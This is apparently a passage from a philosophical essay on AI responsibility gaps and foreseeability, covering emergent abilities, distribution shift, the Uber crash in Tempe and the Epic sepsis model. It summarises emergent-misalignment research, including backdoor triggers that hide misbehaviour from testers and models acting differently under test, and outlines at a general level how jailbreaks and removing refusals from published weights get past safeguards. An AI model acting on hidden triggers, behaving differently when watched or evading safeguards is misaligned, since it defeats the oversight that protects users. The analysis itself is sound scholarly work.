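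Lang and colleagues consider the objection that the radiologist should have recommended the biopsy just in case. They allow that he may bear some ordinary responsibility, but think it strange to give him all of it for a decision he reached together with a machine. They also reject London's defence of opaque systems because they think it assumes that the accepted standard of medical care is morally good enough and that there is nothing wrong with the opacity of doctors' own judgement.

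Lang and colleagues identify four duties that an opaque system may make impossible to fulfil: anticipating where its errors will fall, explaining its diagnoses to patients, accounting for harm afterwards, and preventing the same error from happening again. They propose that people voluntarily take on these responsibilities although they are not to blame. Hospitals and their staff would explain diagnoses and account for harm, and developers would anticipate and correct errors. The radiologist would tell the patient or family that he had relied on the system and was sorry. Lang and colleagues think that refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy.

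Their reason for calling it wrong creates a problem for their claim that nobody is to blame. They say that developers and hospitals chose the system knowing that it was opaque and sometimes made errors, so they foresaw and accepted the gap. But then the developers and hospitals seem to meet the knowledge condition for the decision to use it. They could still be blameless if that decision was justified, as it may be if the system saves lives overall, but their excuse would then be that they took a reasonable risk, not that the system was opaque.

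Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, suggests that the disagreement is really about what doctors owe their patients. He discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own but still owes the family an explanation and an apology, because he had a duty not to hit people. Likewise, a doctor who relies on an opaque system has to answer for a missed cancer, and may have a good answer if the system is better than she is. On this view there is no gap. Someone who insists there is one must think that doctors owe patients something more, such as a minimum standard of accuracy.

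### Are people any less opaque?

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue that lack of knowledge and control cannot be what is special about AI, because people also lack knowledge and control of their own decisions. Psychological research suggests that unconscious stereotypes, hunger and tiredness influence our decisions, and that we often invent reasons for them afterwards without noticing. In one experiment they cite, national flags that participants did not consciously see led them to vote for more central parties. Vallor and Vierkant note that researchers still dispute how well such findings replicate and how much they matter outside the laboratory, but they think the evidence as a whole rules out the traditional picture of people who know why they act and control what they do.

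We nevertheless hold each other responsible. Vallor and Vierkant describe a clinician who misses a diagnosis and cannot say why, even in hindsight. The patient still knows who has to answer for the mistake, and the clinician's reputation and livelihood are at stake. Now suppose the patient uploads test results to an automated system that makes the same mistake, and a medical professional checks only samples of its output. The patient has nobody to turn to. But if a single doctor had invented, built and deployed the system, she would clearly have to answer for it, even though she could not explain the diagnosis either. They conclude that the automated case lacks a person who is vulnerable to the patient's reaction, and they call this the vulnerability gap.

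These cases concern having to answer for a mistake, which is a weaker form of responsibility than being to blame for it. Vallor and Vierkant allow that the clinician's mistake may have been blameless. The cases therefore don't show that the knowledge condition is irrelevant to blame.

The best answer to the comparison with people is that it concerns a different sort of ignorance. The knowledge condition is about the consequences of what we do, not the psychological causes of our decisions. A doctor who reads scans at the end of a double shift may never learn why she overlooked a particular shadow, but she knew that tired doctors overlook shadows. Her mind is opaque to her in the sense that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Opacity of Mind* discusses, because she can know her own mental states only from evidence such as her circumstances and recent behaviour. That evidence can be enough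 for her to foresee mistakes. Testers learn about networks in much the same way, by observing what they do. So the comparison supports the claim that someone can be to blame for an error nobody can explain, but it doesn't show that foresight is unnecessary.

Opaque people and opaque software also differ in practice. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* accepts that human institutions have always been opaque, but argues that people can question a human judgement, appeal against it and sometimes overturn it, which is hardly possible when a system makes millions of decisions a day. Scale affects foresight as well. One doctor's blind spot harms her own patients, whereas a flaw in a popular diagnostic program can harm patients in every hospital that uses it. But a flaw that recurs in hundreds of hospitals is easier to detect if the hospitals report their errors and somebody compares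 them.

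## Capabilities that appear with scale

A developer can predict a larger model's average performance fairly well, but not always which abilities it will have. Defenders of premise 2 rely on this difference. If nobody could have known that a model would acquire an ability, perhaps nobody could have foreseen the harm that someone used that ability to cause.

### Scaling laws

Engineers can forecast a language model's average loss before they train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as models get more parameters, more training text and more compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training. For compute C, the relationship has the form

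L = a × C^(−b),

where researchers estimate a and b from small models. If b is 0.07, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 15%, so a loss of 4.0 falls to 3.4 and then to 2.9. Some of these trends held while the quantity on the horizontal axis grew more than ten-million-fold.

This regularity made large models a safer investment. A company can train a few cheap models and extrapolate from their results to estimate the loss of a model that costs a hundred times more. It has to increase all three ingredients together, because a shortage of one limits the gain from the others.

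However, a scaling law describes one way of training, and training methods improve. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues argued that developers had been using too little text for the size of their models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new ratio of text to model size cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 to 4, with the largest reductions for the largest models. Someone relying on the 2020 law could therefore have underestimated the performance of a company's next model even if they knew exactly how much compute it would buy.

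### Abilities that seemed to jump

A language model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, and arithmetic makes up very little of it. A model can therefore go from failing at addition to succeeding with hardly any effect on its loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

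One example is GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI published in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Anyone who had extrapolated from the small versions would have expected the largest one to fail.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and called them emergent. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. This leaves open whether other methods of prediction would work.

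A telling case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times as much compute, then beat chance. GPT-3's developers, who knew the model best, had misjudged what scale would do.

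Abilities also don't reliably appear at a particular model size. On 14 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters succeeded where older models with 137 and 175 billion failed, possibly because it had better training data. Early research found that training on written instructions helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar results with an 11-billion-parameter model. Even if older models of the same size lacked a dangerous ability, a developer therefore can't assume that a new model lacks it too.

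### Whether the metric creates the jump

In the best-known objection, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long and the test uses exact match, which gives a mark only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

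| Per-token accuracy | Average number of correct tokens out of ten | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has learned a great deal, but its exact-match score barely moves. Smaller improvements after that raise the score from 0.11 to 0.90. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the model in the top row would score zero about nine times out of ten, so it would seem to have no ability.

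Schaeffer and colleagues admit that a model's errors are not independent, so the formula is an approximation, but they could test its predictions. They gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

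Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a similar way. If there are two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 gets no marks, and a model that gives it 0.51 gets full marks. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading. The researchers also produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any, by counting an image as correctly reproduced only if the error fell below a cutoff.

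Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper is more cautious, saying that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have emergent ones. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergent abilities.

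One reply is that the strict metric may be the one that matters. A tenant who asks the housing chatbot for her deadline needs the whole date, and if the reply gets only nine tokens out of ten right, she may lose her home. The same applies to deliberate harm. If an attack on a computer network takes ten steps and fails if any of them is wrong, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in nine attempts. At 99% it will succeed about nine times in ten, so the danger jumps even though the skill has grown smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on what people want.

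Another reply is that drawing a smooth curve afterwards is easier than making a forecast beforehand. Suppose a developer has built models with per-token accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9, and expects the error rate to halve again in the next one, giving an accuracy of 0.95 and an exact-match score of 0.60. If the accuracy turns out to be 0.99, the score will be 0.90, so an error of four percentage points in predicting accuracy produces an error of thirty in predicting the score. Wei and colleagues had already met this problem in 2022. They found that loss on six tests improved in small models while the ordinary scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise.

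In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude that smoother metrics remove some jumps in performance but leave others. For example, models trained from different random starting values can fall into two separate groups rather than spreading evenly around an average.

The objection still weakens premise 2, because it shows that there are often signs of an ability before it becomes useful. A developer who records only pass or fail may miss these signs, so a careful developer would also record how close each failure came to passing.

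### Forecasts made in advance

Researchers have since tried to predict abilities rather than explain them afterwards. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models released in the next.

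The boundary held up well on four of six benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. Between 96% and 100% of later models stayed below it, against a target of 98%. On hard mathematics problems the boundary kept rising, because newer models did better with the same compute. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could also raise the boundary for other abilities.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the boundary missed its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points over the six benchmarks, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6. The researchers also checked the later models only within the range of compute that the earlier ones had covered, to avoid extrapolating. The test therefore does not show that the method could forecast the performance of a model larger than any before it, which is what predicting emergent capabilities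 requires.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for early signs of an ability in models that cannot yet use it. They give a model an expert's solution to a problem and record how highly it rates each next token. A model that cannot solve the problem by itself may still rate the crucial steps highly.

Across 18 models and six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the measure's ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.81 with their actual ranking, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation for ordinary loss on general text was 0.36. In a separate experiment, measurements from early in training predicted later accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

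The method needs an expert solution, so developers can use it only to look for abilities that somebody has already thought of. Patel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolate reliably, so halving the error of an unreliable method can still leave a large error.

Progress looks steadier when averaged over many tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its September 2026 data, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024. At that rate, the best score would reach about 167 in September 2026, which is what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored.

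But Epoch calculated the rate from the same scores, so the agreement is not a successful forecast. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the rate was about 90% higher after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. Someone who had extended that older trend from GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, would have expected about 154 by September 2026, so even the average can surprise a careful forecaster.

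Forecasts for single benchmarks have been further off. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of the best score any model would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected about 13%, and the best model reached about 50%. They came closer on a broad test of knowledge, where they expected 57% and the result was 68%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

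All of these errors are underestimates. A developer who knows this can allow for it, for example by preparing now for abilities that the median forecast puts two years away. After several such errors, developers can reasonably be expected to take stronger precautions, even if they still can't predict how capable their models will become.

### Dispositions that nobody intended

A model can surprise its developer with behaviour that nobody trained it to show, as well as with new abilities. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported an example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a specialised set of examples. Their set had 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws but never mentioned them.

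The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming. In some replies, it wrote that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such replies about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The rate depends heavily on the questions asked, so 20% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations.

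The flawed code alone did not cause the change. When the researchers kept the answers equally flawed but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not become hostile in other conversations. In the original version, the model seems to have learned something general about the sort of assistant that would write such code when the user had no legitimate reason for wanting it. The researchers also trained a model to behave badly only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Anyone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

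Wei and colleagues used "emergent" for abilities that appear with greater size, but here it describes behaviour that appears after narrow training. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced this behaviour in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They also report that experts asked about the result before its publication found it highly unexpected. This supports premise 2 better than most of the evidence about scale, because it shows that the result surprised well-informed people, not just that it departed from a trend line.

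Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, soon identified patterns inside a model that were linked to the bad behaviour, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to correct it. By the time of Berti and colleagues' survey, the finding was part of a general lesson that tuning on a narrow task, or a small amount of contaminated data, can make a model behave badly across many subjects.

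Suppose a software company fine-tuned a chatbot on its own flawed code in 2024, and the chatbot then told a customer to take a dangerous dose of sleeping pills. The company could have said that no one in the field knew this could happen, though a company that did the same in 2026 could not. The later company might not know which question would produce the bad advice, but it could easily have learned about the risk and asked the model some questions unrelated to code.

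### What a developer can foresee, and when

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that deep networks are complex systems in the same sense as the weather, and that their abilities arise from huge numbers of simple parts working together. He cites a study in which changing a single weight by about one part in ten billion at the start of training had as much effect as choosing new starting values for all the weights. He concludes that it is "practically impossible" to predict when an ability will appear.

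The sensitivity he describes is real, but the scaling laws show that some forecasts still work. Each network Kaplan and colleagues trained had its own random starting values, yet the results fell close to their lines. Tiny differences may determine which questions a model gets wrong without much affecting how many it gets wrong.

Emergence can even make prediction easier. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that in physics the word usually means that a simpler description has become available. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics because the behaviour of steel emerges from that of its atoms. Krakauer and colleagues think a sudden rise in a test score is not enough to show this kind of emergence. If researchers found simpler descriptions of what happens inside language models, developers could foresee more.

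Before training a model, a developer can predict its loss well and its scores on familiar tests roughly, but nobody can reliably predict which new abilities a much larger model will have. Partial methods exist and are improving, so reliable prediction is best described as not yet achieved. This unpredictability is a weak excuse for most harms, because a developer who is surprised by an ability can still decide not to release the model.

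Once the model exists, its developer can test it for the ability instead of extrapolating from smaller models. The developer can also check how close the model comes to abilities it doesn't yet have, which gives some warning of the next one. The abilities that remain unknown are mostly those nobody thought to test for. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3. Players found that the right inputs could make it discuss any subject, so a product that seemed to have one purpose gave access to everything the model could do. The game's makers could have discovered this in an afternoon of testing, although testing has limits, which a later section discusses.

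Some abilities are discovered only after a model's release because they depend on a technique that nobody had invented by then. In 2022, two years after GPT-3 appeared, researchers found that it solved reasoning problems much better if the prompt told it to work step by step, even though its parameters had not changed. OpenAI could not have tested for this in 2020 without first thinking of the technique, and even a careful developer might not think of it in time. The excuse of unpredictability is therefore strongest in cases like this, at least for the particular ability.

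A developer may be unable to foresee which abilities people will discover in a model, but since 2022 any developer that reads the research has known that users may get more out of a model than its maker did. It can prepare by keeping the model on its own servers, where it can watch how people use the model and withdraw it if necessary. A developer that publishes the parameters knows that it is giving up this option, because it can't recall the copies.

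## Failures when the world differs from the training data

The careful developer described earlier, who asks the housing chatbot 20,000 questions, learns how often it goes wrong on questions of that sort. This error rate predicts its performance in use only if tenants ask similar questions and the correct answers stay the same. If the questions or the correct answers change, the chatbot may fail in ways the test gave no reason to expect. Defenders of premise 2 conclude that nobody could have known about these failures in advance.

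### What a test score assumes

Developers usually collect examples, set some aside at random, train the network on the rest and test it on the ones they set aside. The test therefore closely resembles the training data. Write x for an input, y for the correct output and P(x, y) for the probability of meeting that pair. The score carries over to use only if

P_train(x, y) = P_use(x, y).

Distribution shift is any departure from this equation, and researchers call unfamiliar kinds of input out-of-distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good test score as a kind of contract that covers average performance only on future data from the same source.

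The equation can fail because the inputs change. For example, an eye hospital may buy a new camera whose pictures have different colours and sharpness, but a doctor would still make the same diagnoses from them.

A model can also fail because some outcomes become more or less frequent. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in four American health systems where the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of sepsis cases and also goes off for 10% of other patients. If 7.1% of patients have sepsis, then among 1,000 patients it will go off for 43 who have it and 93 who don't, so about a third of the alarms are right. If 2.2% have sepsis, it will go off for 13 who have it and 98 who don't, so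 only about one alarm in eight is right. A doctor then has much less reason to believe the alarm, even though it still catches the same share of sepsis cases and goes off for the same share of other patients.

Finally, the relation between inputs and outcomes can change. After a change in eviction law, a tenant may ask the chatbot exactly the same question that tenants asked last year, but the correct deadline will be different.

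### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a developer who knows how conditions will change can't tell from the test score how the network will respond. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on the test. The equation a + b = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, since both 3 and 7 and 1 and 9 satisfy it.

Suppose the ripe tomatoes in a packing shed are both redder and shinier than the unripe ones. One network learns to sort them by colour and another by shine, and both sort every tomato correctly. Then the farm starts washing its tomatoes, so they all shine, and only the second network fails. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so which network the farm got may have depended on the random starting values.

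In other cases the data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer diagnosis program that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did help it score well, so retraining would probably have produced the same fault. Someone who looked through the photographs could have predicted that fault, whereas nobody could have predicted from the tomatoes which rule the tomato sorter would learn.

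To measure underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting point. They then ran stress tests on all 50 networks, checking their performance under deliberately altered conditions.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
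| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The 50 networks scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the standard deviation of their scores, which measures how far a typical network was from the average, was 24 times as large on pixelated ones. On the pixelated photographs, a network two standard deviations above the average got about 24.5% right, and one equally far below it got about 15%. A network's score on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting how well it would do on pixelated ones.

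These differences are still small compared with the fall from 76% to 20%, which affected every network, so the shift itself was a bigger problem than underspecification in this experiment. A developer who had tested any one of the networks on pixelated photographs would have learned roughly how all of them performed on such images.

Underspecification mattered more in a test of 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that scored how similar two sentences were. Every version's scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version scored "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". Across professions, the correlation between this gender gap in scores and the share of women in the job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 between versions. A company that chose a version by its test score would have left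 the model's degree of stereotyping largely to chance.

Developers therefore cannot, even in principle, predict a network's behaviour under new conditions from its test score alone, because networks with the same score behave differently. But they can also run stress tests, which work for any condition that somebody thinks of trying, and repeat them after retraining. However, some models behave differently when they recognise a test, as a later section discusses.

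### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a pedestrian crossing. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, reconstructs how the system classified the woman.

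| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
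| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. When the system finally detected the emergency, it waited a second before acting, because Uber was worried about braking hard for false alarms. By then it could not avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

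The changing classifications look like the errors a network makes on unfamiliar input. But engineers had chosen the rules about earlier positions, crossings and braking, so the car also failed because conditions in Tempe differed from what they had assumed.

Uber was in a good position to notice that difference. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-road and had been trained for such encounters. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed an anticipated risk, so the company foresaw this kind of event, though not this instance.

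Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. Still, Uber could see that it was removing a safeguard without foreseeing this particular crash.

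The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. Yet her inattention was also foreseeable, because research has long shown that people are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail. Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed the camera footage of operators, and about five months earlier the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The NTSB does not assign blame, but its findings suggest there was little or no responsibility gap.

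### The sepsis alarm

Epic, which supplies electronic patient records, provides a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version used logistic regression, which is much simpler than a deep network. The method multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results.

Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

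Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis prediction program on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The alarm missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and only about one alarm in eight was right.

Some of the difference came from how the two sides defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis isn't wrong but identifies sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The relation between inputs and outcomes changes with the definition, since the same patient record can count as sepsis under one but not the other. The program also used antibiotics as a predictor, according to the 2026 study of the four health systems.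 Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score may give them no new information.

Epic's own figures did not predict the poor result in Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent evaluations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have known from Epic's documentation where in this range its own result would fall.

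But the hospital could have found out by letting the program score its patients without showing doctors the scores, then comparing the scores with what happened. The four health systems in the 2026 study did this with the old version after they had replaced it. According to the study, however, hospitals commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients. A hospital that skips this check is like the driver who never has her wheels inspected.

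Epic's second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital retrain the program on its own records. It did better than the first at all four health systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But the cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, a health system in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more patients than it intended.

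According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Some may have confirmed that it works for their patients. Those that had not could hardly claim ignorance four years after the Michigan study. The case also shows that distribution shift can surprise people even when the model is simple, so it does little to support the claim that deep networks are special.

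### Language models in conversation

Chatbot tests usually state a whole task in a single message, whereas people often reveal what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user supply them one at a time. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics. When the researchers put the pieces back into one message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions, so splitting up the wording was not the main cause of the drop.

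The models often guessed too early and then relied on their mistaken guesses. The housing chatbot might do the same if a tenant asked about her deadline and only later mentioned that the notice had come by post.

Another language model played the user, and newer chatbots may cope better, so 39% is not a reliable estimate of the loss to expect today. Before 2025, a developer might not have expected such an ordinary change to cause so large a drop. Since then, published evidence has given developers who test only with complete instructions a reason to test conversations too.

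### Whether a system can recognise the unfamiliar

Distribution shift would be less dangerous if a network could recognise unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 work on when this is possible. The detector has to classify familiar inputs correctly and flag inputs from categories that were absent from training, although it has seen no examples of them. They call the problem learnable if some method satisfies

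E[R(rule learned from n examples) − R(best available rule)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

E means the average over possible training sets, and R is the average error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The same ε(n) must hold for every mixture that might occur.

Fang and colleagues prove that no method can detect unfamiliar inputs in general, because they may overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a machine must use weight to accept tomatoes and reject everything else, and it has been trained only on tomatoes of 80 to 200 grams. If 90-gram plums start to arrive, it may do best to reject anything under 100 grams. If 190-gram apples arrive, it may do best to reject the heaviest items. Training it on more tomatoes would not settle which rule to use, because that depends on which other fruit will arrive.

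Some impossibility results for detecting unfamiliar inputs hold even if those inputs never overlap with familiar ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) confirms this, but finds that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that people should design different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

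Detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs work less well when those inputs resemble the training data. OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 comparison of such detectors for image networks by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, found that the best reached an AUC of about 0.96 on images quite unlike the training photographs, but only about 0.8 on new categories that resembled familiar ones. An AUC of 0.8 means that, given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the detector rates the unfamiliar one as more familiar about one time in five. These figures are three years old and cover only images, so they are a rough guide to what current systems can do.

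Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs raises many false alarms if those inputs are rare. Suppose 10 inputs in 10,000 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of them along with 10% of the familiar ones. It will flag 9 unfamiliar inputs and 999 familiar ones, and the people who check them may soon stop paying attention. Uber delayed its car's braking to avoid a similar problem with false alarms.

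Recognising that an object is unfamiliar also helps only if the system then responds safely. Uber's system several times labelled the woman in Tempe as an unknown object, which was reasonable. But it treated unknown objects as stationary, so the label made it less likely to predict that she would be in the car's path.

No detector that looks only at inputs can notice every shift. If the law changes but the tenant's question stays the same, a detector cannot tell from the question, even in principle, that the old answer is now wrong, though any housing lawyer could point out the change.

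### Foreseeing the shift and foreseeing the failure

Anyone who releases a network can foresee that it will meet conditions its tests did not cover, because hospitals differ, laws change and pedestrians cross where they like. None of the three grades of impossibility makes this impossible to foresee. Developers can often foresee the particular change as well. Epic knew that its program would run in many hospitals, and Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks.

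Developers cannot in practice list every change that could matter, because circumstances combine in too many ways to write down, let alone test. For the same reason, they usually cannot foresee exactly how a network will fail under a change that nobody has listed. If somebody has listed the change, a stress test will often reveal the kind of failure, so a developer who doesn't know about it may not have looked. Under the conditions that Fang and colleagues describe, no detector can, even in principle, catch every unfamiliar input, though imperfect detectors exist for particular settings.

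So the premise is right that many particular failures under distribution shift cannot be foreseen, but the general risk of such failures can be. A later section discusses whether foreseeing that risk is enough for blame.

A developer who cannot list every change can still reduce the number that a system will encounter. Uber already confined its cars to mapped routes and kept them off the road in heavy rain and snow, but it did not restrict night driving and allowed speeds of up to 45 mph. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices and limited the cars to 25 mph.

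## Jailbreaks and the limits of developer control

The developer of a public chatbot can't choose what people type into it, whereas Uber could choose which roads its self-driving cars drove on. Some users look for inputs that make the chatbot produce output the developer tried to prevent. If a determined user can always find one, perhaps the developer never had the control that blame requires.

### Why safeguards leave the ability in place

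A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Gradient descent makes refusing more probable, but it doesn't delete what the model learned earlier about, for example, explosives. Suppose this training lowers the probability that the model explains how to make a bomb from 90% to 0.1%. That 0.1% applies only to requests like those in the training examples. A request in unfamiliar wording is out-of-distribution, so the probability of an answer may be much higher.

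According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, jailbroken models answer forbidden questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards suppress the models' ability to answer these questions but do not remove it.

If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can alter them to remove the refusals. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a test by the London organisation Tech against Terrorism, in which all 13 models altered in this way failed. The organisation also found that users who said they were planning an atrocity got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, while users who claimed to be safety researchers, as a terrorist could, got one in 16.9%.

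Developers therefore add safeguards outside the model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. Staff or software may also review past conversations for signs of misuse and close accounts. Access controls restrict the riskiest abilities to approved users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this combination "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

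If refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on replies each miss one harmful request in ten, and their errors are independent, one harmful request in 1,000 gets through all three. A user who can try 1,000 different requests would then have a 63% chance of at least one success, but a user whose account the company closes after 20 attempts would have only a 2% chance. Real safeguards do worse, because wording that confuses one layer may confuse the next, and a banned user may open another account.

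Developers can also try to prevent an ability from forming by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked well for models of proteins, but that further training by someone who has the parameters might undo the protection.

### Adversarial examples

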